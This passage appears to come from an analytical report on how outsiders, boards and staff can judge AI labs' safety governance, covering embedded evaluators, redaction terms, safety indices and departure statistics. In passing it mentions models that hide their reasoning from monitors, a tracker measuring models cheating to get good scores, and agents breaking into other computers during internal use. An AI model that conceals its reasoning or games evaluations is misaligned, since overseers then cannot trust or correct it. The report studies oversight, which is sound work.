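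Korbak's case shows why labs need precise rules on outside contacts. OpenAI had appointed him to work with the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, who included Greenblatt, so speaking to Greenblatt was part of his job. He says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to third parties or raise concerns. He isn't a neutral witness, but any such mass dismissal could have that effect, even if OpenAI was entirely justified. A lab can limit the damage by listing approved channels and topics, giving dismissed employees written reasons, and having someone outside the research organisation review the dismissal of anyone who has recently raised a safety concern.

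### METR's access at Anthropic

An embedded evaluator gives employees someone outside the lab to talk to who is allowed to see its confidential information. In October 2026 Anthropic announced such an arrangement with METR, a non-profit that tests AI models and studies their risks. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that six METR staff received company computers, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Employees may speak to them as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risk.

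Anthropic employees may not share with METR any customer data, legally privileged material or details of a model's architecture (its internal design). These exclusions protect real secrets but leave gaps. The dismissed OpenAI researchers were worried about a new architecture that hides a model's reasoning. An Anthropic employee with the same worry couldn't describe the design to METR, though METR might still notice the effect by reading the model's notes. The exclusion for legal material could also tempt a lab to have its lawyers commission any study likely to turn out badly.

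Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. It can require redactions only in narrow categories that they defined beforehand, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified. These would be good terms for employees' papers too, but Anthropic hasn't announced protections as strong for the researchers in its own Institute.

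Anthropic plans three tiers of outside evaluators. Only METR is in the top tier, which comes with employee-like access. Evaluators in the middle tier don't have that access but can publish without the company's approval. Those in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need approval to publish.

For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), its staff had already read five passages that Anthropic withheld from the public version of a risk report, as well as a draft of the company's internal review. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), from another exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, included a statement that, except where noted, no additional redacted information was important to its conclusions, so readers could learn whether the redacted information mattered without seeing it.

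### OpenAI's pilot and its successors

OpenAI's pilot ran from 21 July to 11 August 2026, with one researcher each from METR and Redwood Research. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the two researchers could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. They had an escort on site, and their OpenAI-issued devices never left the premises.

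The evaluators gave OpenAI a 61-page report and published a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and it removed some findings. The evaluators had agreed not to disclose the redactions independently, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI removed trade secrets, details that would help an attacker, or something embarrassing. The evaluators said they expected future reviews to be more transparent.

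OpenAI's November programme partly improves on the earlier arrangements. Under it, Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months. The table compares Apollo's terms with those of the earlier arrangements.

| | METR at Anthropic | METR and Redwood pilot at OpenAI | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | 6 | 2 | 6 |
| Contact with staff | Broad, outside excluded topics | Some technical staff | Mainly staff approved by OpenAI |
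| What the lab can redact | Narrow, agreed categories | Sensitive information | Confidential information, including evidence |
| Can evaluators discuss redactions? | Yes, and dispute them | Not independently | Yes, and explain their effect |

According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may not ask Apollo to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. But Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so. The restriction protects OpenAI from rumours but makes it harder to use testimony from the only employee who saw something go wrong.

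The other three evaluators have narrower tasks. METR had proposed a broad survey but will instead examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce has six weeks to assess OpenAI's alignment tests and can't publish results about models that only staff use. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. As thezvi points out, none of them will check whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments.

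The three dismissed researchers regard these terms as a retreat from the "employee-like access" Altman promised evaluators in September. Mother Jones objects in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that OpenAI often approves the individual evaluators and chooses whom they interview. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the published terms support much of the criticism. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for such assessments exist yet, and that it has a process for providing statements about things evaluators learn informally.

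### Who pays and who chooses

Anthropic says that evaluators need expertise, enough access, freedom to publish, and financial and operational independence from the company. METR is fairly independent financially. It has said it doesn't accept payment from labs for its evaluations, though they have given it free model access and computing credits. METR also says it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026.

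Other evaluators may rely more on the companies they examine. Stan Ventures, a marketing site summarising OpenAI's policy, reports that the company compensates assessors with money or subsidised computing power and never ties this to their results. But an evaluator may still worry about the next contract. Suppose a review pays $2 million and a harsh one would cut the chance of another from 90% to 60%. Harshness would then cost the evaluator an average of $600,000, even if nobody offered a bribe. Financial ties can also go beyond payment for reviews. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down.

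METR also depends on the labs for access, which donors can't buy. Anthropic and OpenAI both choose their evaluators, so they may not invite back an organisation with a reputation for being difficult. A lab could reduce this pressure by granting access for several years, letting the evaluator choose its own staff, and promising to publish its reasons if it ends the arrangement early.

Anthropic compares METR's role to that of the examiners regulators place inside large banks. American national banks pay fees that fund their federal regulator, so an inspection can still be sound when the inspected company pays for it. But a bank can't choose its examiners, deny them access to its accounts or remove them, whereas Anthropic still decides whether METR stays.

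## Judging whether the arrangement works

The arrangement works if it changes decisions that needed changing. A lab can give its safety staff good managers, a protected budget and an outside evaluator, and still release what it would have released without them. An employee, a board member and an outsider can each check to some extent whether the arrangement changes such decisions, but they have access to different records.

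| Indicator | Employee | Board member | Outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launches changed because of a safety finding | Cases she worked on | Every case, if directors ask for the records | Delays that the lab announces or staff leak |
| Days between final tests and release | Exact dates for her projects | Exact dates for all projects | Occasional dates in system cards |
| Resources delivered against those promised | Her own team's refused requests | Totals for every team | The promise, and sometimes complaints |
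| Concerns answered in writing | Replies to her own concerns | The whole log | Whether the lab has published a policy |
| Specialists' share of decisions | Meetings she attends | Minutes and written approvals | Formal rules on who decides |

### How each indicator can mislead

The most direct evidence that the arrangement works is a launch that changed because of a safety finding. Suppose the lab with the office agent launches ten products in a year and no safety finding changes any of them. Its models may have been safe, embedded specialists may have fixed the faults months earlier, or product managers may have ignored every warning. A board member can narrow this down by asking how often safety staff requested a change and what happened next.

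A high count of delays and changes can also mislead. A product manager who knows that directors are counting can announce an unrealistically early launch date and then delay it, or add a warning label while refusing two more weeks of tests. Safety staff may also stop asking for changes they expect to be refused. Directors will learn more by picking a few launches at random, without notice, and reading everything the testers wrote.

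The number of days between the final tests and the release indicates whether anyone had time to act on the results. But a lab can lengthen the gap by finishing its tests early and then altering the model. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, asked companies about this for its set of grades, the *AI Safety Index* (2026). Google DeepMind said it had made very minor changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro between testing and release, and that the model card's summary hadn't mentioned them. OpenAI said that outside testers finished only after it had deployed its model widely among its own staff. An agent can break into other computers while only employees are using it, so the time between testing and internal use matters too.

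A team may receive 90% of the computing power the lab promised and still be unable to do its job. Suppose the lab promises a million chip-hours for the year and delivers 900,000, but 600,000 arrive after the year's main launch. Before the launch, the team had only 30% of the promised amount. The lab can also count chip-hours spent on ordinary product tests towards the total. A team that expects refusals may request less, which makes the lab's record of granting requests look better.

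When measuring how often staff concerns are answered, a director should count only written replies that give a decision and a reason. Otherwise, if 48 of 50 concerns get a reply, the rate is 96% even if 40 of the replies only thank the employee for raising the matter. A fall in the number of concerns may mean that staff have fewer worries or that they have become afraid to report them. Outsiders can usually check only a company's whistleblowing policy. The Future of Life Institute found that only two of nine companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, had published one, and the institute's reviewers thought that OpenAI's record didn't match its policy.

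The share of decisions that specialists win depends on which decisions are counted. A psychologist who settles 40 questions about wording and loses all three arguments about launch dates has won 93% of the time. Counting committee seats can be just as misleading, because safety staff with four of nine votes can still lose every vote. A better measure is to look only at disputes and see who gave way, although a lab may have too few serious disputes in a year for a percentage to mean much.

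### Ten departures

Journalists often report departures because names are easier to obtain than internal records. A list of names can look like an exodus even when safety staff leave at the same rate as other employees. Suppose a newspaper names ten people who left a lab's 100-person safety staff in a year. If the lab also lost 300 of its 3,000 other employees, both groups lost 10%, and the ten departures don't show how the lab treats safety work.

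Even a higher departure rate might be due to chance. If each of the 100 safety staff had an independent 10% chance of leaving, the lab would lose between 5 and 16 of them in about 95% of years. Colleagues often leave together, for instance to start a company, so the real range is wider. Outsiders usually can't make the comparison. When the Future of Life Institute asked companies for the size of their technical safety teams, only the Chinese lab Z.ai gave a number ("10+").

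Equal departure rates can also hide a problem. Suppose only five of the 100 safety staff have the experience to judge whether a model is ready, and three of those five are among the ten who left. If leaving had nothing to do with seniority, the chance of losing three or more of the five would be only about 1 in 150. The lab should then check whether its senior product engineers are leaving too. After a share listing, senior people in every department may leave because they can afford to.

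Exit interviews can help explain why people left. Someone from outside the research organisation could ask every leaver, including product staff, whether managers had ignored a serious warning from them. If seven of the ten safety staff who left say yes and only 30 of the 300 other leavers do, the departure rates are equal but have different causes. People who want a reference or still hold shares may hold back criticism, and people who feel mistreated may exaggerate. The interviewer can check specific claims against the lab's records, and may get franker answers by calling again six months later.

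### The AI Safety Index

The newest edition of the AI Safety Index came out in July 2026 and covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas. The Institute's staff collected company documents, news reports and benchmark results up to 3 June. They also sent each company a survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts graded the companies in the areas they knew best, and the Institute averaged their grades. The table shows some of the results beside the Institute's count of each company's technical safety papers since 2023.

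| Company | Overall | Governance and accountability | Information sharing | Safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---:|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B | B+ | 46 |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C | B− | 28 |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C− | B− | 40 |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D+ | 9 |
| Z.ai | D− (0.88) | F | D | 0 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− (0.87) | D− | D | 4 |
| xAI | F (0.65) | F | D | 0 |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D− | 0 |
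| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | D− | 0 |

Small differences in the overall grade mean little. OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02 points. If five reviewers had graded each area, two of them could have closed that gap by each raising a single grade from C to C+. OpenAI's drop from a C+ in the previous edition doesn't prove that it got worse, either, because the Institute had since added indicators on safety incidents and military use, and a new reviewer had joined the panel.

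The grades depend heavily on what companies publish or say about themselves. Ten of the 37 indicators concern information sharing, while only four come under governance and accountability, and three of those are about whistleblowing. No indicator measures how many launches safety staff changed. The Institute does recommend that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to override the Safety Advisory Group, and it finds it unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of the executives. But these comments are about formal rules, which don't show whether executives usually follow the advice of a group they can overrule, or whether a group with a veto ever uses it.

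The Institute acknowledges that it has to trust companies' official reports and that its method may undervalue safety culture. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out that the scores also don't certify how safely a particular model behaves in use. Some indicators reflect the Institute's own outlook. Companies get credit for answering its survey and for endorsing a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until there is broad scientific agreement that it would be safe. A company could reject that policy and still run its safety teams well.

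Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took the results as a sign that the labs' voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a lasting alternative in place. That may be a fair reading of the public pledges, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened. But the evidence ends before OpenAI merged its safety and research teams, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, or Anthropic gave METR access, so this edition can't show whether those changes helped.

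### Promises to the White House

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made voluntary commitments to the White House on matters such as testing their models and protecting them from theft. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored each company using only what the companies had disclosed by the end of 2024. The average company met 53% of the indicators. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%.

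Two of the researchers scored every company separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 judgements (75.6%). Correcting for chance, as with the two clinicians' labels, gives a kappa of roughly 0.51, so the initial scores depended quite a lot on who was scoring. The whole team then discussed the disagreements, which Wang and colleagues attribute partly to the vague wording of the promises.

The indicator that came closest to measuring internal authority was whether a company empowered its trust and safety teams. Only Google and a smaller company, Inflection, passed. Their documents described trust and safety checks before launch and gave the teams authority to use a full range of tools against malicious users. OpenAI failed this indicator despite its top score overall, while Inflection passed despite meeting only 37% of the indicators. Microsoft had hired most of Inflection's staff in March 2024,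 so Inflection's documents may have described people who had already left.

A "no" in this study means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. Companies averaged 17% for protecting their model weights, the files that contain a trained model, but a lab with excellent security has good reasons not to describe it. Some full marks are equally uninformative. Fourteen companies got them for labelling AI-generated audio and images, many because they didn't make any. Wang and colleagues suggest that future commitments specify what counts as evidence and require companies to report publicly on what they did, perhaps after six months.

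### Papers, transparency and model behaviour

To count safety papers, the Future of Life Institute took a list by Zach Stein-Perlman, who created the site AI Lab Watch, and extended it to May 2026. The count includes work that could plausibly help prevent large-scale harm, such as tests for dangerous abilities, and leaves out model cards and research on making models more capable.

OpenAI published 12 of these papers in 2024, more than in any other year, even though it closed Superalignment and lost many of its safety researchers that year. Papers often appear months after the work is done, so some of them may have come from people who had already left. Incomplete data can also make output appear to fall. Anthropic's count of eight for 2026 covers only five months, and the same pace would produce about 19 in a full year, compared with 20 in 2025.

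A lab can raise its publication count by splitting one study into three papers. The count may also fall for a good reason, such as the lab moving its best researchers from writing papers to testing an unreleased model. Even a long list of excellent papers shows only that the lab let its researchers publish, and they may have had no say in any launch.

Researchers at Stanford and three other universities measure disclosure directly in the Foundation Model Transparency Index. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, according to Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026). The researchers changed the criteria and added companies between the two editions, so the fall may not mean the same companies became more secretive.

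Tests of finished models are closer to what customers and the public care about. In December 2026 the AI safety company Gray Swan launched a tracker that compares models on 17 benchmarks. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate of cheating to get a good score, at 0.8%, while Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash reached 62.8%. But another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, was best at resisting instructions that attackers had hidden in the material it was given. The labs' ranking therefore depends on the model and the test.

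A model's good behaviour also doesn't show that safety staff have authority, because a lab may train it well and still ignore its testers. Gray Swan says it funds its public evaluations independently and controls the findings. But its co-founder Zico Kolter chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which is relevant when an OpenAI model comes first.

### Asking the staff

A survey could show whether safety staff think their work changes anything, but its value depends on who answers. Suppose a lab sends questions to its 100 safety staff, 40 reply, and 24 of those say that managers have ignored a serious finding. That is 60% of the replies, but the share among all 100 could be anywhere from 24% to 84%, depending on what the other 60 would have said.

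An outside organisation should run such a survey, because staff may not trust their employer's promise of anonymity. It should not publish results for groups so small that a manager could guess who said what. Asking product staff the same questions would show whether the complaint is specific to safety work.

*Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought, Report Says* (Perrigo, 2024) is an early account of lab employees' fears. It describes a report that the US State Department commissioned from the company Gladstone AI, which spoke to more than 200 experts, including employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic. The account doesn't give the number of employees, the sampling method or the response rate. One person thought their lab was lax about safety because it didn't want to slow down. Another feared that their lab couldn't contain a very capable system.

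Gladstone's chief executive called the project a "de-facto clearing house" for the concerns of researchers who doubted that their labs would avoid catastrophe, so worried employees probably had more reason to take part than contented ones. The report is good evidence that some employees had these fears in early 2024, but not of how common the fears were. It is now mainly of historical interest, because several of these labs have since reorganised their safety work.

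Interviews also may not show how many people disagree with a view, even when the researcher describes the sample. *Big Picture AI Safety* draws on interviews with 17 AI safety experts, held between March 2023 and February 2024, who were chosen partly because they were easy to reach. If seven of them expressed a view, the other ten didn't necessarily disagree, because the subject may never have come up. A lab's exit interviews will have the same problem unless the interviewer asks everyone the same questions. The 161 studies of responsible AI work can't make up for this, because few of them looked at frontier labs.

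### Two invented labs

Suppose two labs each have 4,000 employees and launch ten products in a year. Lab A has a large safety team that can only advise, while Lab B has a small one that can stop a launch.

| In one year | Lab A | Lab B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Safety staff | 200 | 20 |
| Safety papers | 30 | 2 |
| Safety staff who left | 20 (10%) | 2 (10%) |
| Concerns answered in writing | 96% | 80% |
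| Safety votes on the nine-member release committee | 4 | 1, with a veto |
| Launch changes that safety staff requested | 6 | 4 |
| Requests that changed the launch | 1 | 3 |
| Promised computing power delivered before launches | 30% | 90% |
| Typical days between final test results and release | 1 | 9 |

An outsider would probably prefer Lab A, which has more safety staff and publishes far more. Lab A could even pass the test of empowered teams in Wang and colleagues' White House study, which accepted evidence of either adequate resources or authority. The two labs have identical departure rates, and Lab A answers a larger share of concerns even though its arrangement works less well.

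The labs differ most clearly in what happened to the safety team's requests, how much computing power the team had before launches, and how long the lab had to act on the results. At Lab B, the team withdrew its fourth request after the product manager answered its objection. The numbers are small, though, and if both labs had treated requests alike, Lab B would still have got at least three of the four changes about 12% of the time. A board member or an embedded evaluator should therefore read the records of all ten requests. If Lab A's only change was a new warning label and Lab B postponed a launch by a month, the difference is probably real.

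Lab B's team may also be too small to find everything. Suppose each lab runs the test with 20 planted faults, and Lab A's team finds 18 while Lab B's finds 9. If each lab acts on these findings as often as it granted the requests in the table, Lab A will fix about 15% of the faults before launch (0.9 × 1/6) and Lab B about 34% (0.45 × 3/4). These estimates are rough, because planted faults may be easier to find than real ones and managers may take some findings more seriously than others. On these numbers, Lab A could fix about 68% of the faults without hiring anyone if it gave its team the authority that Lab B's has. Lab B could reach the same level by finding as many faults as Lab A, but it might need another 180 people to do so.
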